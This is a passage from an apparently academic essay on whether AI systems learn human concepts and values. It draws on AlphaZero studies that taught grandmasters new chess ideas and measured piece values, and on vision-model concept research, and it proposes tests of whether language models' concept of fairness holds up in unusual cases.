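In one example, the natural move is to bring White's bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero first attacks with the bishop, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreats it to that central square. This takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king. White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a loss of three points by the usual count, and still have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved.

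Each grandmaster in the study first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or explained the concepts, and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
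|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and did worse on two. One grandmaster called an idea useful but "not natural". Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept, because it had only four participants and the puzzles varied in difficulty. The grandmasters may also have simply learned to look for stranger moves. The study didn't test this with a comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero games.

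Some superhuman concepts can probably be taught, at least to the best human experts. The study can't show how many, because the researchers selected concepts that a weaker program could learn from a few examples. The candidates they rejected might also be too hard for people to learn, or might not be real concepts.

The rules of chess fixed the grandmasters' goal throughout the study. Learning about the bishop's detour changed only how they tried to win, and AlphaZero's choices were a good guide to which moves were right. By contrast, teaching the citizens to understand plan D's institutions might help them see what the plan would do, but it might also change what they want, and no program could show them which answer was correct.

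### Concepts of things and concepts of wants

Most of this research concerns concepts of things, such as objects in photographs and pieces on a board. There is much less direct evidence on whether capable systems keep human concepts of what is good, fair or worth having.

Chess provides some evidence about value. McGrath and colleagues worked out how much each piece contributed to AlphaZero's evaluation of a position. During training, these values moved close to those people teach beginners, such as nine points for a queen and one for a pawn. Players value a queen because it helps them win, and AlphaZero was also trained to win, so it is unsurprising that it reached similar values. In de Font-Reaulx's terms, AlphaZero learned what is worth having as a means to something else. This gives little reason to expect a system to learn what people value for its own sake, because no shared aim would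 lead it to those values.

Versions of AlphaZero trained with the same aim preferred different moves when that aim didn't favor one over another. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points. Experts consider two replies to the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening, about equally good. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the alternative more than 85%. Systems with the same training could likewise reach firm and opposite conclusions about whether plan D is better than a familiar reform, if people's wants don't determine the answer.

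The vision research also suggests that social concepts may be harder to match. Muttenthaler and colleagues easily recovered the concepts people use to compare animals and food, but did much worse with sports and royal objects. Whether an object is royal depends more on human customs than on anything visible in the picture. Fairness presumably depends on customs too, though a language model trained on human writing has far more evidence about them than a vision network has.

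The earlier experiments on ethics questions and on helpful and harmless answers showed that language models contain information about human values. But in those experiments, an answer was correct if it matched human judgments of fairly ordinary cases. A model could pass such tests with a concept of fairness that differs from the human one in less ordinary cases, much as the vision networks label photographs correctly while relying on the wrong parts of them.

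A better test would give increasingly capable models unusual cases that are still simple enough for people to judge, such as the small imaginary school that trains children to want certain jobs. If the more capable models agreed with people less often about whether those children choose their work freely, that would be a warning about plan D. If they agreed more often, that would be some evidence that the concept survives, at least as far as people can check.
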